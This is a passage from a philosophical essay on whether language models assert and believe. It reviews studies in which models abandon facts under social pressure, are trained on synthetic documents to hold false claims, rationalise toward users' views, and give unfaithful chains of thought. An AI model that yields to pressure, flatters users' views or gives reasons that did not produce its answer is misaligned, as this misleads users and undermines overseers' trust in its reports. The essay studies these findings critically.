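6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Liars are not a counterexample, because the fifth step requires only the ability to cooperate, which liars have even when they aren't using it. Almotahari is more worried by a comparison from Freiman and Miller. They argue that an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, so it should also be one when a computer makes it, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. He replies that passengers may be taking the employee's word but learning from the computer as they would learn the time from a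 reliable clock.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Almotahari supports with a claim about what people owe one another. In a joint activity, someone who benefits from a partner's respect and gives none back is, in his word, "mooching". So if models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. He holds that we don't, and infers that they have none for us. But anyone who already thinks that models cooperate can conclude from the same conditional that we do owe them some. Discursive respect is modest, so this conclusion is less extravagant than it sounds. Such respect might amount to taking account of what a partner is trying to do in the conversation, for instance by supplying the facts it needs for an answer, which users already do, although for their own sake.

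Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about assertion, not belief. A person who didn't care about any listener could still have beliefs about where the food was. Almotahari also raises a doubt about whether models know what words mean, but he doesn't claim to prove that they don't.

### Positions between assertion and noise

In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. The system must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, but a model that developers have further trained for correctness may meet it. This makes sense in terms of the functions that Millikan and Dretske discuss. If training keeps a way of answering because its answers are true, then the function of that way of answering is plausibly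 to describe things correctly.

Sanctions are harder to test for. When a person makes careless claims, people stop relying on her. Users can stop relying on a model too, but that isn't enough to count as a sanction, since they would also stop relying on a broken thermometer. A person can respond to losing credibility by defending what she said, apologising or taking more care. Within a conversation, a model can do something similar, which a thermometer can't. Whether the loss must also matter to the one who suffers it depends on whether reason-giving requires goals or feelings.

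Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which an AI system speaks on behalf of a person who is answerable for the content. This description fits an airline's chatbot when it states the airline's refund rules, but it fits less well when a general chatbot tells someone where Balzac was married, since neither the company nor anyone else has agreed to vouch for the answer. Sambrotta rejects the proxy view of ordinary chatbots for this reason.

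Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne treat assertion as a matter of degree and place chatbots in the middle, with children who are just learning to talk. Sambrotta, who reports their proposal, objects that such "proto-assertion" requires partial sensitivity to inferential norms, and that models have none. But the probes about incompatibility and withdrawal should reveal whether a model is partly sensitive to these norms, and he has ruled it out beforehand. The comparison with young children has a different weakness, because children and models might fall short of full assertion in very different ways. A toddler wants things and knows her way around the house but can barely give a reason for anything, whereas a model can produce reasons at length.

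The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe. His view draws on Kendall Walton's work on pretence, in which a prop helps settle what is true in the game. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump hidden in the bushes is a bear they haven't noticed. Sometimes people play such games to learn or say something about the prop, as when someone explains where Lecce is by saying it is in the heel of Italy. Similarly, a user can pretend that the chatbot has told her something and learn from its output without anyone having made an assertion.

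Fictionalism explains why chatbot outputs resemble assertions so closely, and no result on the test could refute it, because a fictionalist can treat passing the test as part of the pretence. However, in the children's game the stump contributes only its size and place, and the children have to supply the growling. A chatbot supplies its own replies, including replies to objections the user has just thought of. If these replies are coherent, the explanation must lie largely in the chatbot, which leaves less for the pretence to explain. Many users also don't seem to be pretending. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the pretence account altogether and argue, from ordinary observations of what ChatGPT does, that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

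Frankish separates belief from assertion. He asked an early version of ChatGPT where Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It added correctly that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that someone who wanted to see where he was married should go there. In another trial it said Paris. Frankish thinks that, on an undemanding view of belief, the model believed that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, because we need to suppose this to predict its answers. But he denies that it was informing him of anything. People inform one another because they have needs that they can't meet alone, and a model has no needs. The only desire he sees reason to attribute to it is to play what he calls the chat game, which means giving replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear by human standards.

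Frankish's reason for denying that language models make assertions is less persuasive on Brandom's scorekeeping account. A bored clerk who tells travellers the platform number only because it's her job has still asserted it, and they can hold her to it. Frankish could reply that she intends to inform them as part of her job, and that the model has no such intention. But on Brandom's view, her commitment comes from what she said and how others may treat it, and they needn't look into her motives.

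Another part of Frankish's account is closer to discursive belief. He holds that people also have "superbeliefs", which are commitments to use a sentence as a premise in explicit reasoning and to act on what follows. For example, someone who accepts that she should avoid a certain additive, and that these crackers contain it, puts the crackers back. Models, he thinks, are capable of such reasoning but make no further use of its results. This was a fair description of systems that only chatted. It is less accurate for a model that works out which file contains an error and then uses a tool to edit it, though Frankish could still say that the edit serves the user's purpose rather than the model's own.

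Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* reports Pete Wolfendale's position that models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but that their outputs still mean something. Wolfendale compares these outputs to rumours. A rumour comes from many people and nobody in particular stands behind it, yet it can be false, and we can question it and trace where it came from. So a model's outputs belong to the game of giving and asking for reasons even if the model is not one of the players. The comparison captures how a sentence can have consequences without an author who is answerable for it. But chatbots routinely answer questions about what their claims are based on, which a rumour cannot do.

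### Fact or decision

Most of these disagreements are about status, and it isn't obvious what would settle them. Leighton (2025) argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that disputes over whether models take part in linguistic practice conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency, and treats participation as relative to a framework. If that is right, two people could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it speaks.

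Part of the status clearly depends on what people decide. A country could change the age at which a lease binds people, and it could make companies, users or even the systems themselves liable for models' outputs, without first discovering anything about models. Scorekeeping in Brandom's sense also has no official scorer, so one user may treat a model as having committed itself while another treats it as a search engine, and nobody has the authority to overrule either.

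But such decisions can be mistaken. If a village held the parrot answerable and blamed it each time it announced food that wasn't there, the blame would achieve nothing that a change of reward wouldn't, because the parrot could neither defend its sentence nor take it back. Mistakes in the other direction have been far more serious. Courts in slaveholding states refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people. Enslaved people still believed what they had seen and could say why, even though the courts denied them a standing. Apart from being cruel, the refusal misjudged them, because they could do everything that giving evidence requires.

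In both cases, people can criticize the decision by pointing to what the speaker can do. So when they disagree about whether a model deserves the status, the factual part of the dispute is about its abilities, and the rest is about how to distribute blame and liability. Blame and liability matter a great deal to anyone a chatbot has misled, but they tell us little about whether the model believes anything, so the ability reading is better for answering that question.

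A defender of the status reading can reply that this takes the abilities for granted. Withdrawing a claim means cancelling a commitment, and a system that never had any commitments has none to cancel, whatever words it produces. On this view, the test already describes the model's outputs as if the model had the status, so it doesn't measure abilities that exist apart from the status. The reply is consistent, but it applies equally to the one-year-old who calls a cow a dog. If her parents can make her answerable just by treating her as answerable, people could do the same for a model. But if she must first have some capacity that makes this treatment appropriate, we can find out whether a model has that capacity too.

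## How language models behave when their claims are challenged

To pass the test for discursive belief, a model must withdraw a claim when given a good reason to and keep it otherwise. Three studies are relevant to this test. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models to give up well-established facts without offering contrary evidence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on false claims and then had another model argue against those claims. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models contrary advice and told them how reliable the adviser was. In the table, a good challenge is one that gives the speaker a reason to doubt the claim.

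| | Claim held | Claim withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Good challenge | Too stubborn. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on a false claim mostly kept it when an opponent pointed out contradictions. | As it should be. Slocum and colleagues found that models often dropped a false claim that they had only read in their instructions. Kumaran and colleagues found that models switched more often when the adviser was more reliable. |
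| Bad challenge | As it should be. Sokol and colleagues found that some models of February 2026 would not give up a fact for the sake of friendship. | Too pliable. Sokol and colleagues got every model to give way under some form of pressure. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model often switched on advice no better than a coin toss. |

There are results in every cell, so nobody can settle the matter by citing one striking conversation.

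### Pressure without evidence

Sokol and colleagues used five facts: the Earth is not flat, the Apollo landing was real, Barcelona is not the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and two and two make four. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek that were available in October 2025, and eight successors in February 2026. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure, adapting each move to the model's last reply:

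- Epistemic pressure attacks the model's claim to know anything, on the ground that it only reproduces its training text.
- Relational pressure asks the model to put trust or friendship ahead of the fact.
- Concession exploitation turns the model's small admissions into larger ones.
- Meta-argumentative pressure criticises the way the model argues instead of what it argues for.

The researchers tried to get each model to concede something it could not consistently hold alongside the fact, without giving it evidence about the Earth or the Moon. Relational pressure alone made all eight October models give way, usually within three to eight exchanges. Several of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, replied that trust does not override accuracy and held their position. They gave way later, when the researchers turned to sceptical arguments about knowledge and criticised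 how the models were arguing.

Sokol and colleagues ran five fresh conversations for each model and fact and counted a single collapse as a failure, so a model that held firm four times out of five got the same mark as one that never did. They acknowledge that this shows only that a collapse can happen, not how often it does. They also concede that they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the February models had firmer beliefs or just better safeguards, though they suspect safeguards. In one conversation GPT-4o, after agreeing that the Earth is flat, described how ships and stars would look from a flat Earth. The model might have formed a new belief and drawn out its consequences, but the researchers accept that it might only have been working out what follows from a supposition.

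The researchers also counted suspending judgement as giving way, which is a problem when the model is responding to sceptical arguments. A philosophy student may conclude in a seminar that she can't know whether she has hands, and then pick up her bag and leave. Because she picks up the bag, we don't think she ever stopped believing that she has hands. The researchers ended each conversation as soon as the model gave way, so they did not find out what it would have done next. If a model agreed that the Earth is flat and then planned a flight from Tokyo to Los Angeles across the Pacific, we would have reason to think its agreement was shallow.

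The student may be accepting a claim without believing it. Friedman and Duede (2026) use this distinction, which comes from Michael Bratman, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on for some purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, whatever she believes. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, while acceptances vary with what is practically at stake. Relational pressure changes the stakes but not the evidence, so a model that calls Barcelona the capital of Spain to keep a friend may have accepted this only for the conversation. The model may also have merely accepted the correct answer in the first place. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately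 and watch the model in other tasks.

Sokol and colleagues conclude only that models lack core beliefs, which are commitments so basic that people interpret everything else in light of them. Most human beliefs aren't like that. Someone who thinks her friend still lives in Germany will change her mind as soon as a reliable person tells her otherwise, but she did believe it until then. A model without core beliefs could still have beliefs of this ordinary kind.

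The more serious criticism is that even the February models could not treat a claim as more certain than the arguments against it. Someone who hears a clever argument that two and two don't make four can reasonably infer that one of its premises is false, even before she knows which one. This is a way of responding to reasons, and anyone who argues well enough will be able to talk a model out of a claim if it can't do this. It is harder to say whether people would do much better, because the comparison with people comes from earlier work in philosophy and psychology, and this study did not test people in the same conversations.

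### Advice of known quality

How much a challenge should count is often a matter of opinion. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the challenger a stated reliability. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to each answer. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other answer. This second model was invented, so the researchers could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

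If the model's initial confidence is *p* and the adviser's reliability is *r*, probability theory fixes what its confidence should be after contrary advice:

*New confidence = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]*

A model that is 80% sure and hears contrary advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should end up about 63% sure, and should keep its answer. In general it should switch only if it was less confident than the adviser is reliable. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that the researchers studied most closely, switched far too readily:

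| Adviser's reliability | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

A model that was 70% confident in one of two answers would usually switch to the other when an adviser who was right half the time disagreed, even though such advice is no better than a coin toss. Across all levels of adviser reliability, contrary advice moved the model's confidence about two and a half times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect.

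In the trials behind these thresholds, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a row of x's, so it could not see what it had said. "Withdrawal" is therefore a slightly odd word for what happened, since the model had no visible claim to withdraw. When the model could see its answer, it switched much less often, in 39% of the trials with contrary advice, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. Kumaran and colleagues liken this to choice-supportive bias in people, who tend to stick with an option because they have already picked it.

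To check whether the model was simply copying the answer already in the text, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one, presented as its own. The model changed these planted answers 75% of the time and its real ones only 9% of the time, so it must have been processing the question again. It still kept about a quarter of the planted answers.

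GPT-4o also tended to defend an answer it could see and to overreact to contrary advice. Both GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are old models by now, and newer ones may do better. But even Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser was more reliable, and less often when its own confidence was higher. It responded to the right things by the wrong amount, as people often do, which is different from being unable to respond to reasons.

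### False claims that training puts in

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether engineers can make a model believe something false rather than just repeat it. One of their false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They had another model write about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents in which 450°F is standard. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they took a copy of the model without this training and put the claim in its instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions.

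They looked for three signs of belief. A model that believes the claim should use it in tasks that never mention it, such as writing a program for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. It should stick to the claim under scrutiny. Its internal activity when processing the claim should also resemble its activity when processing things it knows.

The copy of the model trained on the false claims and the copy that had only read them in its instructions both used them in other tasks, except for the most absurd ones. In a debate of four turns, a second model then pointed out contradictions that followed from the claim. The copy that had only read the claim often gave it up, while the trained copy usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent with details from the invented documents. Telling the trained copy that it had been trained on something false, and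 should reason from first principles, made little difference. The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, more time to think, but this hardly helped. If it took one side early in its reasoning, it rarely changed sides later.

The table lists this as stubbornness, but the model may not have made a mistake. A cook who had read thousands of recipes that all said 450°F would be right to distrust one stranger who disagreed. She could also check the temperature by baking a cake, whereas the model could only weigh one set of texts against another, and its developers had tampered with the texts.

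Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much less stable. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Friedman and Duede mention a view on which beliefs are fragmented, so that different settings bring out different ones. This would fit the gravity case, but it would also make it harder to say what the model believes about gravity without specifying the setting.

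Some models gave up their claims about the shape of the Earth while another defended an invented baking temperature, but these results don't contradict each other. One likely reason for the difference is that Slocum and colleagues' debates were about cakes, whereas Sokol and colleagues attacked the models' right to claim anything at all. Sokol and colleagues also counted a single collapse in five conversations, while Slocum and colleagues measured what proportion of answers fitted the false claim. The two studies used different models as well.

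The internal evidence is mixed. A probe is a simple program that learns to sort statements into true and false from a network's internal activity alone. Ordinary probes classified most of the false claims as true, both in the trained copy and in the copy that had only been given them in its instructions. But the instructed copy gave up the claims in debate, so a claim can be classified as true by such a probe without being a stable belief. A stricter probe distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge and failed only on the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn against reading this as hidden disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that difference.

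Training a model separately on each false claim is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked slot in its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of invented facts, with the relevant fact in the slot each time. They then gave it new facts and measured how often it acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 to 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts. But when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the claim more often than a model trained on that particular fact.

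Sutradhar and Roger next rewarded the model for answers that didn't mention the slot, and its scores improved further. They point out that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the training targeted what they were measuring. The same problem affects any behavioural test of belief. If developers reward a model for citing evidence and not giving in to appeals to friendship, it will probably do better on tests of those behaviours, and we will need new kinds of challenge to find out whether anything else has changed.

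### One belief behind many answers

A model can give up a belief for good reasons only if it has something steady enough to give up. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for this steadiness without challenging the models. They asked whether a single hidden number could explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players have secret roles and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the social science cases, it read about an experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

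For every case they collected 16 outputs, each from a separate prompt. Three were probability judgements, one given as a number and two chosen from a scale. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, many of which put the same choice in different words. For example, in one prompt they told the model to recommend kidney screening if the chance of disease was at least 10%. In another they offered a bet that would win nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. In a third they described missing a case as nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who only wants the best average result should say yes to all three if she thinks the chance of disease is above 10%, and no to all three if she thinks it is below.

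The hidden number, *z*, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how strongly the model believes that, say, the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no question *j*, the researchers assumed that

*logit Pr(the model says yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)*

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The number *β* is always positive, so a stronger belief makes a yes more likely, and a large *β* means that the model changes sharply from no to yes. Together *α* and *β* fix the value of *z* at which the change happens. Suppose that it happens at *z* = 0.1 and that *β* is 2. Then the model will recommend screening about 84% of the time if *z* is 0.2, and about 18% of the time if *z* is 0.05. When the model has to state a probability, the assumption is that its answers scatter around *z* itself.

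In these formulas, a higher *z* can only push every answer the same way. This matters because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formulas were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder worked out *α* and *β* from one set of cases. For new cases, they estimated *z* from the model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

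For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability generally rose with general ability. Adding a second hidden number made no noticeable difference. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the full method's predictive power, so their stated confidence is a good guide to their decisions.

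The researchers also used formulas fitted only to the other two kinds of instruction to predict how models would bet, and formulas fitted to two areas to predict answers in the third. These predictions still worked well for the strongest models but much less well for weaker ones. Weaker models also tended to need a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept the same choice worded differently. This difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the researchers checked for it and one of the two newest in any of these experiments.

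The results are good evidence against the idea that a model's responses to different wordings are unconnected, but weaker evidence of discursive belief. A hospital risk calculator that used a formula to work out a patient's chance of kidney disease, and compared it with any threshold a doctor typed in, would get an almost perfect score. But it could not give reasons for its answer, or revise it if the doctor mentioned that someone had mixed up the blood samples. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

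They also tested whether the belief belongs to the model in general or to one particular run of it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times. After each piece of reasoning, they collected five independent probability estimates that continued from the same text. With 30 cases in each area, this gave 750 estimates per model and area. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Knowing the estimates from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those from another, though usually less well than knowing other estimates from the same piece.

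So two users who ask one model about the same patient may get somewhat different opinions, each fairly stable once the model has written out its reasoning. In interpreting the experiments on withdrawal, we should therefore remember that a model that says "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another hasn't necessarily given up a claim. Two doctors with the same training can likewise disagree without either having changed their mind. This doesn't settle who or what would hold the beliefs.

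### Whether the stated reason did the work

When a model defends a claim, the reasons it gives may be unrelated to why it made the claim. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it records how the model reached its conclusion.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several signs that a chain of thought is unfaithful. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, and give a plausible argument each time. The answers can't both be right, so the arguments probably didn't produce them. In other cases, a model changes its answer because of a hint in the prompt and constructs a justification for the new one, or its steps lead to one conclusion and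 it states another. Models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not completely.

Researchers can also alter the chain itself to test whether the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which they cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a mistake in the third step changes the answer, the model was using that step, whereas an answer that stays the same whatever the steps say didn't depend on them. The paper also reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the experiment used only one kind of hint, on one set of exam questions. Even when every step contributed to the answer, the chain may omit the most important influence, such as what the user obviously hoped to hear.

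Reading a network's internal activity offers another check. Sutradhar and Roger use the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, to translate activity in the middle of the network into the words it favours, including words that never appear in the answer. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up much more than usual when the original model processed an answer that treated a false fact from its instructions as true. This did not happen after the training that was meant to make the model believe the fact. The trained model had written the answer, so the original model wasn't doubting its own words. But the result suggests that a network can register a claim as false while processing text that affirms it, as we would expect if models can go along with things they don't believe.

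People also give reasons that aren't their actual ones. A manager might prefer a candidate because he went to her old school, but sincerely say it is because he has the most relevant experience. She is wrong about why she prefers him, but she still believes that he is the best candidate. As Sokol and colleagues note, psychologists have found that people will invent excuses to protect a belief that matters to them, even when they recognise evidence against it. If giving unfaithful reasons ruled out belief, people would have far fewer beliefs than we think.

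On the scorekeeping account, she is still committed to the reason she stated. If a colleague shows that another candidate has more experience, she has to find a different reason or change her mind. If she produces a new reason every time somebody refutes the last one, but her preference never changes, her colleagues will conclude that she isn't open to reasons on this subject. We can apply the same standard to a model without knowing what produced its first answer. The chimpanzees that changed their choice after finding a stone met a simple version of this standard, because they gave up a conclusion when the evidence for it no longer held. Inserting mistakes into a model's chain of thought is a similar test, but it changes the reasoning covertly. It would be better to refute the reason openly and see whether the model gives up the claim or produces another reason.

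People also tend to rationalise in defence of their own views, whereas models often rationalise towards the user's. Sokol and colleagues cite research that found this tendency in models trained partly on people's ratings, probably because the raters preferred answers that agreed with them. A manager who praised whichever candidate her visitor seemed to like would seem to have no opinion of her own, however good her arguments were. But Gemma defended answers it could see and Llama defended its cakes, so models don't always side with the user.

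## The objection that a language model's intentionality is borrowed

However well a model defends a claim, people wrote the text it learned from and people decide what its answers mean. A critic can argue from this that the model has no beliefs:

1. A system has beliefs only if some of its states have original intentionality, which no other thinker confers on them.
2. A model's words are about things only because people wrote the training text and people interpret the output.
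3. Nothing else in the model is about anything.
4. So the model has no beliefs.

Critics often leave out the third step, but the argument fails without it. The ink in a person's diary has only derived intentionality, but nobody concludes from this that she doesn't believe what she wrote, because we look for her beliefs in her, not in the ink.

The word "borrowed" covers three claims. The first is that a model's words get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. The second is that the standing of a claim comes from the people who keep score. The third, held by the philosopher John Searle, is that only conscious states have content of their own. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

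### Meaning copied from the training text

Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) works out the claim about writers in the most detail. They use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues proposed the basic idea first.

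A photocopier has no beliefs, but it can produce meaningful words. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, which by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. A photocopy of her page has derivative meaning, because it is causally connected to what she wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If the page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident, the copy would still be about Shakespeare.

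But language models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so their output can't get all its meaning from copied sentences. Lederman and Mahowald address this problem by considering simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a collection of texts and prints them. Each word is a copy and means something. But if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, as if the wind had blown sand into the shape of the letters. Another program takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the name with a different one from the collection. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program has kept the structure of the original.

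Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves intelligibility. It learns from intelligible text and produces intelligible text, and it would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence can then inherit the meanings of its words from the training text, along with the "glue" that holds them together. Correct grammar alone wouldn't be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense.

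This explains how a model's sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no mind. It also limits how much the critic can credit to people. Suppose a model is given a new story and prints "The food is in the left box." People supplied the words and the story, but possibly nobody had drawn that conclusion before the model printed it.

### A name the model made up

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no one in the training text used it for him.

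In a harder version of the task, the model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts, and describe it using those names. Both the names and the things named would be new. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at this but did not test it.

If these names refer to anything, and a model can only borrow reference, somebody must have supplied it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

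- **The people who rated answers during training.** But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this stage of training could do the task well enough too.
- **The developers, who intended the model's words to mean something.** But suppose one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
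- **The user, who intends the name to stand for whoever the text describes.** But a program that generates random prompts might produce the same request by chance. The answer would still seem to be about Robespierre, though no user had intended anything.
- **The reader, who can work out whom the name stands for.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but a reader can also make sense of a sentence that the wind has written in sand, and they think such a sentence means nothing.

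A bibliotechnist could give a simpler answer. Suppose a hospital's software replaces patients' names with invented ones before researchers see the records. "Marion Starlight" refers to a particular patient because it replaced her real name, even though nobody ever called her that and the software has no beliefs about her. GPT-4's new name could likewise get its reference from the old words around it. The words "pamphlet" and "executed" keep their meaning from the training text, the description they belong to fits Robespierre, and the name refers to whoever fits that description.

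However, Lederman and Mahowald's case for beliefs depends more on what the model can do with the name than on the name itself. If a user asks where Marion Starlight died, the model can answer "Paris", whereas the hospital's software cannot answer. The simplest way to predict such answers is to suppose that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, this is evidence that the model really has that intention. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Critics who reject interpretationism need not agree, but they still have to explain what in the model makes its answers fit together, which they cannot do just by pointing out that people wrote the training text.

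### Whether words need intentions behind them

Bibliotechnism holds that a model's words have borrowed meaning, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Their main example is a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had no reason to think she meant the animal.

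They extend this from ambiguous words to all words. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and any string of letters could have meant something else in some possible language. So something has to determine which conventions a speaker is following, and in their view her beliefs and intentions do. These can be implicit, so a child can use the word "bat" without having the idea of a convention, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she says it.

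Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. Before a model processes text, a program breaks the text into tokens, common strings of characters that need not be meaningful units, and gives each a number. "Bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. Engineers could train the same kind of network on protein sequences, and nothing in it records that its numbers stand for words. Training also rewards the network for predicting tokens, so they think that if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. In their view, readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Readers can still learn from the output because they usually choose the interpretation most likely to be true and useful.

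The point about "bat" is true only of the first step in processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that earlier systems represented "bank" the same way whether the text was about rivers or money, and that the transformer, the type of network behind current models, solves this. It repeatedly replaces the numbers that represent each word with new ones that depend on the surrounding words. So the numbers for "bat" start out the same in a text about caves as in one about cricket, but soon differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a difference in numbers isn't by itself a difference in meaning. That is true, but the same goes for a difference in how nerve cells fire, and they don't conclude that Sita means nothing.

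Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on this community's text would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to whether text is intelligible, only to statistical features that happen to go with it. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from either community's pages, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are usually meaningful. So the argument doesn't show that a model's words are meaningless. It does show that if a model's words mean what they mean in English, this is because it learned them from English speakers and not because of anything inside the model, which supports the claim about writers.

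Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to use a word with the meaning other people gave it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the word's history of use is enough. In their example, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because the name already had a history of use before the model was trained on it.

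Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" after hearing the name isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the aardvark. They conclude that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. But the example shows only that a new intention can break the name's link to the emperor, not that keeping the link requires an intention. The link might hold unless something breaks it. An example from Leighton supports the same point. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" without intending to tell anyone anything, a passer-by who finds the note can still read it and take an umbrella.

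Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that inferential role could give a model's words meaning. A model may follow the logical rules for "and", for example by going from "A and B" to "A". But an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, follows the same pattern without saying anything. They conclude that the pattern makes "and" meaningful only if A and B already express claims. This is a good objection to defining "and" by itself, but Brandom starts with whole claims and with inferences such as the one from "scarlet" to "red", and an AND-gate has nothing like those. The objection still applies on a larger scale, because a community could make all the inferences we make and yet use "tomato" to talk about limes.

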